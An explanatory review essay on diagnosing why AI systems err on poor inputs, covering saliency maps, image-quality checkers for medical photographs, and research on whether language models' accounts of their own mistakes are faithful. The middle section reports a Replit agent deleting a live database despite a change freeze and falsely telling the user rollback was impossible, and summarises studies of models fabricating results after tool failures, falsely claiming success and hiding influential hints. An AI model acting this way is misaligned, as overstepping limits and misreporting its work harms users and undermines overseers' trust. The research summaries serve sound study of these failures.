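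The high score may overstate how well the probe identifies the cause of an error. In this comparison, the visual-evidence failures were all artificially degraded pictures and the unknown entities were all clear ones. A probe could separate them by detecting blur, noise or compression, without any information about what caused the failure. A harder test would include degraded pictures of things the model does not recognise even when the picture is clear. The random-guessing baseline of 31.4 is also puzzling, because the researchers write that they made the two groups equal in size, which should put it near 50. The probe's score of 97.0 is still far above either figure.

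Even so, the probe shows that the models' internal states strongly reflect this kind of degradation, though their answers may not. Vo and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues in which vision-language models rarely flagged artificially degraded medical images as poor, even when the prompt asked them to.

Once a model had recognised the subject, the probes were much worse at finding the cause of an error. They could barely distinguish a fact the model lacked from one it failed to recall, scoring 53.5 compared with 49.8 for guessing.

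Vo and colleagues also used the predicted causes to choose a remedy. OpenAI's GPT-5 then repaired pictures, identified subjects, rewrote questions or supplied facts, and the original model answered again. Accuracy rose by 30.8 to 39.3 percentage points. In most settings, the largest share of the gain came from questions for which GPT-5 had supplied facts. The study compared accuracy before and after this help, so it does not separate the effect of choosing the right remedy from the effect of getting help from a stronger model.

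The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept and list conditions they left out, including low light, occlusion, unusual viewpoints, cropping and poor framing. They also did not test rotation, which was common in the photographs by blind people that Garg and colleagues studied. One of those photographs, of a box of Kraft macaroni and cheese, is blurred, badly framed and rotated.

### Why an explanation can degrade along with the input

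A saliency map shows which part of the picture the system used, so it seems to identify the cause of an error more directly. But the software computes the map from the same internal values as the system's answer, so the same flaw can damage both.

Grad-CAM, a common method, works on image classifiers that contain many small grids of numbers, called activation maps. Each grid has high values where the network detected a certain pattern. To explain the label "fish", the software first calculates how much the score for "fish", y, depends on each grid A(k):

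α(k) = (1 / HW) · Σ ∂y / ∂A(k, i, j), where the sum runs over all positions i, j in a grid of height H and width W.

It then adds up the grids, weighted by these numbers, and sets negative values to zero:

M = max(0, Σ α(k) · A(k)), where the sum runs over all grids k.

The result, M, is the saliency map. Blur changes the grids A(k), which changes the score and the weights. If the fish's outline has disappeared, the patterns that used to mark its position are weak or absent, and whatever patterns remain determine the map.

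In *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022) measured this drift by correlating each degraded picture's map with the map an ordinary network produced for the clear version. A correlation of 1 means the two maps rise and fall together across the picture. In a photograph of a man with a fish, medium blur reduced the network's confidence in "fish" from 100 to 39 per cent. It also shifted the map's highlight to the man and reduced the correlation to −0.31.

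Maps drifted on photographs with shifted colours and on scenes altered to look like night, though colour shifts did less harm than blur. In pilot tests, snow, fog and frost caused moderate drift, while noise, JPEG compression and changes in brightness or contrast caused little.

### Training the map to stay in place

The usual remedy for blur is to train the network further on blurred pictures. Zhang and colleagues found that this improved the answers but left the maps badly off, since the training rewarded only the right label. Their own network, DebiasedCNN, learns three tasks together by minimising one total error:

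L = L(label) + w₁ · L(map) + w₂ · L(blur level).

The first term penalises wrong labels. The second penalises differences between the map for the degraded picture and the ordinary network's map for the clear one, so nobody has to mark the important areas by hand. The third penalises wrong estimates of how blurred the picture is. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

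Both the maps and the answers improved. For one strongly blurred picture from a wearable camera, the ordinary network's confidence in the right activity was 2.7 per cent and its map had a correlation of 0.11. The retrained network reached 99.2 per cent and 0.96. The result for the fish photograph is less convincing. At medium blur, the retrained network's map had a correlation of −0.10, lower than the 0.17 for a network given only further training on blurred pictures, although the researchers present the retrained network's map as the better one.

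Zhang and colleagues call a map faithful if it resembles the map for the clear picture. This is different from identifying what produced the output. When the ordinary network's map highlights the man, it correctly shows that the network is using the wrong part of a blurred picture, and a user could take that as a warning. Retraining helps if the network really does use the fish afterwards. But training a map to look right also makes it less useful as evidence. Zhang and colleagues caution that someone could retrain an unfair model's explanations to make the model appear fair.

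### What people did with the maps

In the first of two user studies, 32 people marked the important parts of ten clear pictures on a grid. They then saw each picture, either clear or blurred, with three maps: the ordinary network's map for the clear version, the retrained network's map and the ordinary network's map for the picture as shown. They rated how well each map represented the label. On blurred pictures, the map for the clear version averaged 7.83 out of 10. The retrained network's maps averaged 6.00 to 7.21, depending on the amount of blur, and the ordinary network's drifted maps averaged 3.05 to 4.98.

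The second study tested whether the maps helped people identify the picture. The analysis covered 155 participants. Each saw seven pictures, each with a label and one map, and estimated how likely each of ten labels was. With weak blur, they chose the wrong label in 18.2 per cent of trials with drifted maps and 9.5 per cent with the retrained network's maps. Each combination of blur and map had about 120 trials, so these rates amount to roughly 22 and 11 mistakes. With strong blur, people were right about 80 per cent of the time, and the type of map made no clear difference.

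Under strong blur, participants still rated the retrained network's maps as more helpful than the drifted ones (0.60 versus −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3). Some wrote that they followed the map because they had nothing else to go on. One thought a drifted map had made a blurry picture clearer, and realised that the map highlighted the wrong spot only after seeing the sharp version. People's ratings of an explanation are therefore poor evidence that it improves their decisions.

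The second study also leaves out the case that matters most for failures, in which the map explains a wrong prediction. According to the appendix to the 2020 version of the *Debiased-CAM* paper, the researchers always showed the map for the correct label, even if the network might have predicted a wrong one. The study could therefore show that a good map helps people confirm a right answer, but not that it helps them reject a wrong one, so it cannot provide a recovery rate.

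### Explaining a poor electrocardiogram

Portal Telemedicina, a Brazilian company, had a more practical use for saliency maps. Technicians in local clinics record electrocardiograms (traces of the heart's electrical activity), and specialists elsewhere read them. About 7.5 per cent of the company's medical exams are low quality, for example because an electrode is in the wrong place, a wire is frayed or the patient moved. The specialist often discovers the problem after the patient has gone home, possibly far from the clinic.

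*Towards the Use of Saliency Maps for Explaining Low-Quality Electrocardiograms* (Lucic, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that flags low-quality electrocardiograms while the patient is still there. At the usual rate of low-quality exams, 68 per cent of its flags were correct and it caught 42 per cent of the low-quality exams. Out of 1,000 exams, 75 would be low-quality. The classifier would flag about 32 of these and miss the other 43, and it would also flag about 15 good exams.

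To find out what explanation should accompany the flag, the researchers interviewed two executives, three developers and four technicians. They showed them three kinds:

- a saliency map that coloured the parts of the trace that mattered most to the classifier
- a counterfactual example, in which a normal stretch replaced the faulty part of the trace
- a mock model card, a one-page summary of the classifier's data, intended use and limits

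All nine participants found the saliency map useful, and almost all thought it the best choice for technicians. One said the less information technicians received, the better. Participants suggested combining the map with the counterfactual example, and the researchers recommend such examples for training technicians. Nobody thought the model card would help technicians during an exam, though most considered it suitable for executives or doctors who need a wider view. Several participants worried that some users would leave the work to the AI and others would refuse to use it.

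These opinions about mock-ups don't show that technicians fix more exams. A red patch shows where the trace is bad, but the technician still has to work out whether the cause is a loose electrode or a restless patient, which need different remedies. Drift may be less of a problem here than in the blur experiments, because half of the 10,000 exams used to train and test the classifier were poor.

Lucic and colleagues planned to test the map in six clinics under three conditions: the flag alone, the flag with a map, and no AI. Each clinic would use two of the conditions, switching halfway through. The system would record whether technicians agreed with each flag and whether they repeated the exam. According to AIhub's *Applying explainable AI algorithms to healthcare* (2022), the study was to run for twelve weeks, and Lucic was awaiting the results that October. *Studying AI Explanations to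 Improve Healthcare for Underserved Communities*, an undated post by Partnership on AI, a non-profit partner in the project, still describes the study as upcoming.

The researchers do not appear to have published the full comparison. In *Inteligência Artificial reduz taxa de repetição de ECG em 40%, aponta estudo*, a web page last updated in October 2024, the company Portal Telemedicina reports that cardiologists' requests for repeat electrocardiograms fell by 40 per cent in the participating clinics. It calls the result preliminary and does not separate the effect of the flag from that of the map.

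The flag alone could account for a drop of that size. If the classifier still caught 42 per cent of poor exams, and technicians successfully repeated every exam it flagged, the number of poor exams reaching cardiologists would fall by 42 per cent. The map may have helped technicians repeat the exams successfully, but only the comparison between the flag alone and the flag with a map could show whether it did.

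### Removing the supposed cause

The best way to check a named cause is to remove it and see whether the error goes away. If an app gives blur as the cause of a wrong caption, the tester takes a sharp photograph of the same product from the same position, in the same light, and asks the same question. The tester also needs a new, equally blurred photograph as a control, because some models give different answers to the same question and no two photographs are identical. If sharp pictures repeatedly produce the right answer and blurred ones do not, blur caused the error. Adding blur to the sharp picture should then bring the error back.

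The test is harder when several flaws occur together. Removing the blur from the picture of the Kraft box might not correct the caption, even if the blur contributed to the error, because the label would still be rotated and partly out of the frame. With three flaws, a full test needs eight versions of the picture, one for each combination. Rotation is the easiest flaw to remove, since software can turn a picture upright with almost no loss, while fixing blur or bad framing usually requires a new photograph.

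A picture repaired by a generative model is a weaker test because the model can invent detail. Vo and colleagues used GPT-5 to repair pictures, so some of the smaller models' improvement may have come from information about the subject that GPT-5 added.

A tester can check a saliency map in a similar way, by covering the highlighted area and then covering an area of the same size elsewhere. If the system's answer changes only when the highlighted area is covered, the system probably used something in that area. If an electrocardiogram electrode is suspect, the technician can reattach it and record again while the patient is still in the clinic.

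If an error persists with a sharp, upright and well-framed picture, the next step is to name the subject in the question, as Vo and colleagues did. If the model then answers correctly, it had the fact but did not retrieve it when given the picture alone. If the answer is still wrong, the model probably lacks the fact, and another photograph will not help.

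## Whether a language model's account of its own mistake can be believed

A user can ask a chat assistant why it went wrong, which is easier than repeating the question with a better photograph. The assistant usually gives a fluent reply with a reason, but the reason may be wrong.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had put a freeze on changes. When he questioned it, the agent replied that it had run unauthorised commands, panicked in response to empty queries, and broken an instruction to wait for human approval.

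The agent also told Lemkin that he could not get the data back. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) quotes his post of 19 July, in which he wrote that the agent had claimed that rollback, the function that returns a project to an earlier state, did not work for databases, and that it had destroyed every version. Lemkin then found that rollback did work.

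Reports differ on how the data was recovered. Fortune writes that Lemkin recovered it manually, while SFist (2025) writes that Replit confirmed a restoration from backup and called the agent's claim a hallucination. All the accounts agree that the agent was wrong. According to what appears to be Replit's own documentation, quoted in The Stack, a rollback includes "any database changes". A user who believed the agent might have given up on data that was still recoverable.

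### What the model works from

When a user asks "Why did you do that?", the software adds the question to the conversation, and the model writes an answer one token at a time, as it does for any other reply. The wording of the question affects the answer. Goedecke points out in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin had berated the agent and asked it to write an apology letter to Replit's support staff. An agent given such a request will probably write about a "catastrophic failure" whatever caused the deletion.

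In a more extreme example from AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, the blogger asked ChatGPT to revisit the advice it had supposedly given a month earlier to hire a giraffe as the chief executive of a start-up. No such conversation had taken place, so ChatGPT could base an account only on the question.

In a real conversation, a model generating each new token can draw on the internal values it computed for earlier tokens, including those of the mistaken answer, as well as the text itself. These values could carry traces of what led to the mistake, but researchers disagree about how much models use them. Some think a self-report is mostly a plausible reconstruction, much like what an outsider would guess from the same transcript. Others think models have some real access to their own workings and that training can extend it.

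The difference matters only for some causes. A truncated file, a failed tool or a missing attachment leaves evidence in the conversation, and a model can report it simply by reading. An unreadable image is also part of the input, although the model may not register that it is unreadable. Why the model followed one instruction and ignored another is a fact about its internal computation. The Replit agent's statements were a mixture:

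| What the agent claimed | Where the evidence is | What a user can do |
|---|---|---|
| It ran commands that deleted the database | The record of commands | Read the record |
| It broke an instruction to wait for approval | The conversation | Reread the instruction |
| Rollback would not work | Replit's software and documentation | Try the rollback |
| It panicked | Inside the model, if anywhere | Nothing direct |

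The agent could be right about the deletion and the broken instruction without any access to its own workings. Its claim about rollback concerned Replit's software, and confessing to the mistake did not make that claim more reliable. A human programmer might write "panicked" after such an accident, and nothing in the published accounts shows that the word describes a process in the model.

### Failed tools and missing files

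Causes that are visible in the conversation should be the easiest to report. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,024 questions that a model could answer only by calling a tool, such as what the balance of a fictional bank account was. The tool never returned a usable value. It either returned an error message or reported success with a damaged, outdated or missing value.

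The main analysis covers the 688 questions that asked for something the tool was supposed to provide. A second model sorted the responses, and the researchers calculated:

dishonest rate = (unsupported values given without a warning + refusals with a false reason) ÷ all responses

A false reason might be that the model has no permission to look up balances, when in fact the tool had returned garbage. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with an instruction to base its answer on the tool's result, had a dishonest rate of 14.1 per cent. The rate depended heavily on the type of failure:

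| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| An error message (server error or time-out) | 0% |
| A result cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| No data | 8.1% |
| A result without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| Outdated information | 18.6% |
| Corrupted characters | 23.3% |
| The word "redacted" in place of the value | 45.3% |

The two highest rates may overstate the harm, since they include replies that repeat the corrupted characters or the redaction mark as the answer, and most users would notice that. An outdated balance is more dangerous because it looks like a real one.

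*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports a similar pattern with realistic faults, such as locked databases and truncated query results. The type of fault mattered more than the choice of model. Agents fabricated answers at rates of up to 38 per cent when a fault returned partial data, but tended to report the failure honestly when they were denied access outright.

A blurred photograph, like a failed tool that reports success, produces no error message, because the file opens normally. A model may even fail to report that an image is missing. *Mirage Probes* (2026) cites a study by Asadi and colleagues from the same year in which vision-language models gave confident and often correct answers to questions about images they had not been given.

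Language models can misreport a failure even when the conversation plainly shows it. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 tasks with such failures, including missing attachments and crashed programs. With no special instructions, the models falsely claimed success in 22.8 per cent of responses. In 28.3 per cent, they supplied details they could not have had, such as the contents of a file they had never received.

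The false claims were concentrated in tasks where the user applied certain kinds of pressure. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Nemotron Super 3 falsely reported success at a rate of 85 per cent when the prompt forced a choice, and close to zero when it was neutral or merely urgent. Sethi and colleagues found no dishonesty after error messages, probably because their questions put no such pressure on the model. However, Zhu and colleagues used different tasks for each kind of pressure, so they could not isolate the effect of the wording.

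Both teams greatly reduced the problem by requiring the model to state whether it had what it needed. Sethi and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt telling the model to write a retrieval status of "OK" or "FAILED" before answering. Dishonest responses fell from 97 to 6 out of 688. Zhu and colleagues required fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action, and false success fell from 22.8 to 0.8 per cent. A general instruction to be transparent lowered it only to 9.3 per cent.

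The models could report the failure, but did so reliably only when the format included a place to report it, as with the option to abstain in the fog study. A required status field might also make a model report failures that did not happen. Zhu and colleagues did not test this, because every tool in their tasks failed.

### Whether stated reasoning mentions what changed the answer

To test a model's account of its reasoning, researchers need to know what changed its answer, so they plant a cause themselves. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises an early example, a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' written step-by-step reasoning did not mention them.

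In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a larger test on reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The researchers inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 per cent.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of the six hints, which all pointed to the same wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and a third that it came from a stolen answer key. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to the suggested answer, which happened 10,276 times, and then calculated:

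faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the overall acknowledgement rate was 69.7 per cent. It ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to model size. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 per cent, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgement and possible changes to the model.

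The rates also depend on the judge. A second method, which combined keyword rules with a panel of three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent. For Qwen3.5-27B, it gave 98.9 per cent, compared with 68.3 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. No people labelled a sample to check which was right. The studies therefore show that models often leave out what swayed them, but the exact rate is uncertain.

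Models acknowledged the influence of the stolen answer key in 79.4 per cent of cases, but that of their own supposed earlier answer in only 35.5 per cent. In a long conversation, an assistant's earlier answers are always present and may keep influencing later ones, yet the assistant may not mention this when a user questions it.

A model's final reply can be less informative than its reasoning. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6 per cent of the final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. Another possible explanation is that the prompt asked them to select one answer, and a short reply has little room for anything else. Either way, a user who reads only the reply often misses a cause that the model had written in its reasoning.

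The problem also occurs without artificially planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examines contradictions in ordinary use, such as a model giving the same answer to two logically opposed questions and justifying it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length did better than others, though not perfectly.

These omissions support the view that self-reports are reconstructions. The cases in which models acknowledged the hint are weaker evidence that they have access to the causes of their answers, because most of the hints were written in the prompt. A model could mention the professor because the prompt did, without any information about how much the professor had influenced its answer.

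### Planting a cause inside the model

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by planting the cause in the model's internal activity instead of the prompt. Lindsey works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models he tested. He first recorded a model's activity as it was about to reply to "Tell me about dust", and subtracted its average activity for other words:

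v(dust) = activity for "dust" − average activity for other words

He then multiplied this pattern by a chosen strength and added it to the model's activity while it answered a different prompt. In that prompt, he told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one. The word appeared nowhere in the conversation, so the model could not find it by reading. A response counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identified the word correctly.

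Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials when the injection was at the best strength and location in the network. In 100 control trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one. Lindsey also checked that the injections did not make the model say "yes" more often to unrelated questions. So the reports depended on the model's internal state at least some of the time.

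In most trials, the models did not report the injected thought. When "ocean" was injected, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean remained calm. Performance was much worse when the prompt did not explain the experiment. When the model was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of its 50 responses suggested real detection. Similarly, when a user asks "What went wrong?", neither the user nor the model knows in advance what kind of cause to look for. Lindsey adds that even successful reports contained details the model may have invented, such as how the injected thought felt.

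In another experiment, Lindsey made Opus 4.1 appear to have made a mistake by inserting an out-of-place word, "bread", into its reply, then asked whether it had meant to write the word. The model normally called it an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's internal activity from before the word, it more often said the word was intentional. The conversation was the same in both cases, so the model's answer must have drawn on that earlier activity. But the claim of intent was false, because Lindsey had inserted the word himself. A model can therefore draw on its internal states and still explain its output incorrectly.

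The two most capable models in the study, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, did best, which suggests that newer models might do better. But among the other models, performance was not strongly related to capability. Models with only the initial training on text did no better than chance, so the later training seems to matter a great deal.

### Training a model to explain itself

Training might teach models to use any access they have to their own workings. Binder and colleagues argued that models might use such access to describe their own outputs. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to internal processes and to the influence of parts of the prompt.

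In the test that comes closest to explaining a mistake, they added a hint such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions and ran Qwen3-8B with and without it. The true effect of the hint is the difference between the two answers:

effect of h = d(M(x), M(x without h))

Here M(x) is the model's answer to the full prompt x, h is the hint, and d measures whether and how the answer changed. The comparison works like replacing a blurred photograph with a sharp one. The researchers then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict this difference from the full prompt alone. To test whether a model has an advantage in explaining itself, they also trained Llama-3.1-8B in the same way to predict Qwen's answers.

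| Model making the prediction | Exactly right about Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% |

The gap of 25 points between the two trained models is good evidence that a model has real access to its own workings, because both learned from the same examples. Llama's score shows that an outsider can also predict fairly well by learning which hints tend to work. The untrained model's score is harder to interpret because the model predicted a change only 8.6 per cent of the time and about half of the answers in the set did not change, so it should have been exactly right more often than the table suggests. Even so, its low rate of predicted changes fits the studies of planted hints.

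The advantage may come more from similarity between models than from a model explaining itself. In another task, the researchers trained models to describe what particular patterns inside Llama-3.1-8B respond to. Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76.2 out of 100, and its predecessor Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, a difference within the margin of error. The less closely related Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. Li and colleagues conclude that an explainer does better when its internal activity resembles that of the model it explains. They warn that people should still check such explanations with stricter methods in high-stakes settings.

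OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a different kind of self-report. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second text, called a confession, after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubts. During training, a separate model scored the confession only for honesty. This score did not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model was not penalized for admitting a fault.

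In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" without counting the words reliably. In its confession, it reported that it had missed the word counts.

OpenAI tested the method on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of all cases. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke its instructions. If it had done so in 22 per cent of cases, for example, it would have left a fifth of its violations unconfessed. OpenAI ran the evaluation itself, and its post calls the work a proof of concept.

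The experiment shows that training can make a model more likely to report faults it can recognise, but not that the model can explain what caused them. A confession lists the instructions the answer violated, which the model can often identify by rereading the conversation. OpenAI also found that most failures to confess occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not recognised its mistake.

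Models often fail to detect errors caused by poor images, so they cannot report them. The method of Li and colleagues might suit these errors better. Developers could run a model on blurred and sharp versions of the same photographs, then train it to predict from the blurred version whether a better picture would change its answer. Li and colleagues worked only with text, so this approach is untested on photographs.

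## Whether users can correct the input once told what is wrong

Studies of nurses, patients, heart-scan staff and blind people show how well people can improve a poor picture, but few of them separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of trying again.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examined a Google program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Nurses in Thailand took the photographs. The researchers observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics and found a conflict between the image quality the program required and what clinics with limited resources could deliver.

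In the blog post *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Google user experience researcher Emma Beede writes that lighting varied between the clinics and that some pictures were blurred or had dark areas. The program could mark such a picture "ungradable" because the flaw might hide a part of the eye that had to be visible. Clinicians used to working in a particular room may still be able to read the picture, and Beede notes that such disagreements can lead to frustration.

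A nurse who is told what is wrong with a picture may still not know how to fix it. A retinal camera takes its picture through the pupil, which narrows in bright light, so a bright room can produce a dark picture. A nurse who responded to "too dark" by switching on a lamp would make the next picture worse. The usual remedy is to darken the room, which may be impossible if other staff are working in it.

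The original study protocol automatically referred patients with ungradable pictures to an ophthalmologist, so a bad photograph could send a healthy person to a specialist. After observing the clinics, the team changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable pictures alongside the patient's medical records and decided whether a referral was necessary. This did not improve the pictures, but according to Beede it reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety. Her post gives no figures for these reductions.

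### A reason with every rejection

A patient photographing a rash with a phone can usually move to a window or hold the phone further away. Vodrahalli, Ko and colleagues (2023), in *Development and Clinical Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence Support Tool*, tested whether patients take better photographs when software names the flaw. The software was the second version of TrueImage, which checks photographs for dermatologists.

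The researchers developed it with 1,700 photographs that 650 Stanford patients had submitted for remote appointments. Dermatology residents graded each photograph from 0 to 4 according to whether a doctor could make a clinical decision from it, and 37.7 per cent were too poor. *Quality and Perceived Usefulness of Patient-Submitted Store-and-Forward Teledermatology Images* (Jiang, Flynn and colleagues, 2022) reported almost the same share in a separate survey, in which ten dermatologists judged the quality of patients' photographs sufficient 62.2 per cent of the time. They found the photographs useful for a decision only 55.1 per cent of the time, so some photographs of sufficient quality were still not useful.

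TrueImage 2.0 combines the outputs of four neural networks and six simpler algorithms. It first checks whether a photograph is good enough. If not, it gives one or more of four reasons: blur, poor lighting, bad zoom or cropping, or "other". It gives "other" when it rejects a photograph without detecting any of the first three flaws, so the patient learns that the photograph is inadequate but not how to improve it. The residents labelled about a sixth of the poor photographs "other".

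The researchers tested the software on 357 photographs it had not been trained on. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random photograph with a flaw gets a higher score for that flaw than a random photograph without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The software scored 0.78 for poor quality overall, 0.84 for blur and 0.70 for lighting. The abstract gives no figure for zoom and cropping. For lighting, the software ranks about three in ten pairs of flawed and unflawed photographs wrongly, so some patients will probably get the wrong advice about it.

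The researchers then gave the tool to 98 adults who had come to two Stanford clinics with a skin problem. Each patient photographed their own skin with an iPhone and could retake the picture before submitting it, so the first submission was one the patient considered good enough. If the software rejected it, the patient saw the reason and could try again. After four unsuccessful attempts, the software chose the best of the submitted photographs. Three dermatologists graded the photographs, and the researchers used the middle of the three grades.

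Among the 98 patients, the number with a poor photograph fell by 68 per cent between the first submission and the final photograph. If 37.7 per cent had started with a poor one, as in the earlier collection, the number would have dropped from about 37 to 12.

### What another attempt achieves by itself

The pilot had no control group, so it cannot show how much of this improvement came from the reasons. Someone whose first photograph is bad may take a better one simply by trying again. Suppose that every photograph has a 37.7 per cent chance of being poor, whatever the patient has been told, and that the software catches every poor one. After a single retake, the share of patients with a poor photograph would be:

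0.377 × 0.377 = 0.142, or about 14 per cent.

Luck alone would produce a reduction of 62 per cent. With three retakes, the maximum in the pilot, the share would fall to 2 per cent, a reduction of 95 per cent. Real retakes are less effective, because the software misses some poor photographs and a patient who stays in the same dim corner will probably take another dark picture. A 68 per cent reduction could still have occurred without the reasons, though the calculation does not show that they were useless.

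To measure the effect of the reasons, researchers would need to compare results with no check, with a rejection alone, and with a rejection and a reason, as Lucic and colleagues planned to do for electrocardiograms.

The study conditions probably made success easier too. A coordinator at the clinic made sure patients understood the software, and the study excluded people who could not read or write English or photograph their own skin. A person at home with a rash on their back has no coordinator and may need someone else to take the photo.

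Giving patients instructions before the first photograph might achieve some of the same improvement. A review article, *Artificial intelligence and skin cancer*, cites a study in British primary care in which photographs improved after patients learned "4 Key Instructions", one of which asks for at least one near and one distant picture. Vodrahalli and colleagues note that patients often take inadequate photographs even with instructions. Instructions can raise average quality and still leave many poor photographs, which a check after the photograph is taken can deal with.

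More specific reasons might also help. In *Explainable Image Quality Assessments in Teledermatological Photography*, Jalaboi, Winther and Galimzianova (2023) describe ImageQX, a network that can identify bad framing, bad lighting, blur, low resolution or a problem with distance. They trained it on 26,635 photographs and validated it on another 9,874. This validation can show whether ImageQX identifies the right flaw, but not whether patients can fix it. Patients can easily change the distance, but they may need a different phone to fix low resolution.

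Stanford has since built a TrueImage app that patients can open on their own phone or tablet. According to Stanford Medicine's *Explore SEAL Apps*, patients are expected to keep taking photographs until the app accepts one, and a clinical trial finished recruiting in autumn 2023.

### Heart scans the software rejected

Trained staff can also struggle to produce an image that software will accept. *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence* (Baillie, Stewart-Lord and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 clinicians, nine patients and five developers about EchoGo Pro, a program that interprets stress echocardiograms. These are ultrasound scans that show how the heart copes with extra work. At the two English hospitals studied, patients received dobutamine, a drug that makes the heart beat faster and harder.

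The developers advised staff on how to take suitable images. Some clinicians said the problems decreased over time, but others continued to have difficulties. Staff said the software rejected scans they considered good. It seemed to accept straightforward images but often rejected those of patients with more complex conditions. One clinician said the team sent only the clearest and best images.

Some of the advice conflicted with ordinary practice. Staff sometimes inject contrast, a substance that makes the heart easier to see on ultrasound. The software seemed more likely to accept scans made without it, so staff were advised to avoid contrast if they could. Following the advice might get a scan accepted but leave the cardiologist with a worse picture.

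Repeated attempts to get acceptable images also kept patients on dobutamine for longer. Clinicians worried that this increased the risk of side effects, and one described the effect as "not significant but certainly not absent". Patients found the drug uncomfortable, and some were frightened.

The program's reports arrived 20 minutes or more after the scan, when many patients would already have been on their way home. A rejection that took that long would come too late for staff to move the probe and try again.

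These are the views of staff at two hospitals that had tested one product, and the study did not count rejected scans or side effects. Still, they show a drawback absent from the TrueImage pilot, in which retaking a photograph took only a little time.

### The failed action or its cause

*Explainable AI for System Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2020) provides the comparison that TrueImage lacks. In the study, 45 people watched videos of a simulated robot failing to pick up and move an object. One group received no explanation. Another learned which action had failed, for example that the robot could not detect the object. The third also learned why, for example that something was blocking the robot's view. After each of 12 videos, participants had to identify the failed action and a remedy.

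Both explanations named the failed action, and both helped people identify it. People who also knew the cause were significantly better at choosing a remedy than those who knew only the action. Hearing which action had failed made people more confident that they had identified it, but did not make finding a remedy feel significantly easier. A message such as "could not read the label" might likewise leave a user sure of what went wrong but unsure how to fix it.

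The researchers ran a larger version in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021). This time the robot had to move an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. The researchers recruited 80 people and excluded ten who had diagnosed every failure correctly before receiving any help. The remaining 70 formed five groups of 13 to 15:

- no explanation
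- the failed action
- the failed action and its cause
- the failed action and the last action that had succeeded
- all three pieces of information

Each participant first diagnosed six failures without help, then 12 more with their group's type of explanation, if any. All participants saw their accuracy score after each of the 12. The group without explanations had as much practice and feedback as the others, so it is a proper control.

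The researchers measured improvement with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a person's diagnoses of a given cause that are right, and recall is the share of that cause's actual occurrences that the person identifies. Each person's improvement is their F1 score with explanations minus their F1 score before. Each p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explanations had no effect.

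| Comparison | Identifying the failure | Identifying the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations with the cause, compared with none | p = 0.0012 | p = 0.007 |
| Explanations with the cause, compared with those without it | p = 0.014 | no significant difference reported |
| Explanations with the last successful action, compared with none | p = 0.003 | p = 0.006 |

Telling people the cause clearly helped them understand the failure. The evidence that it helped them choose a remedy is weaker, because it had a clear advantage over naming the action alone only in the 2020 experiment. The later experiment had about 14 people per group, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

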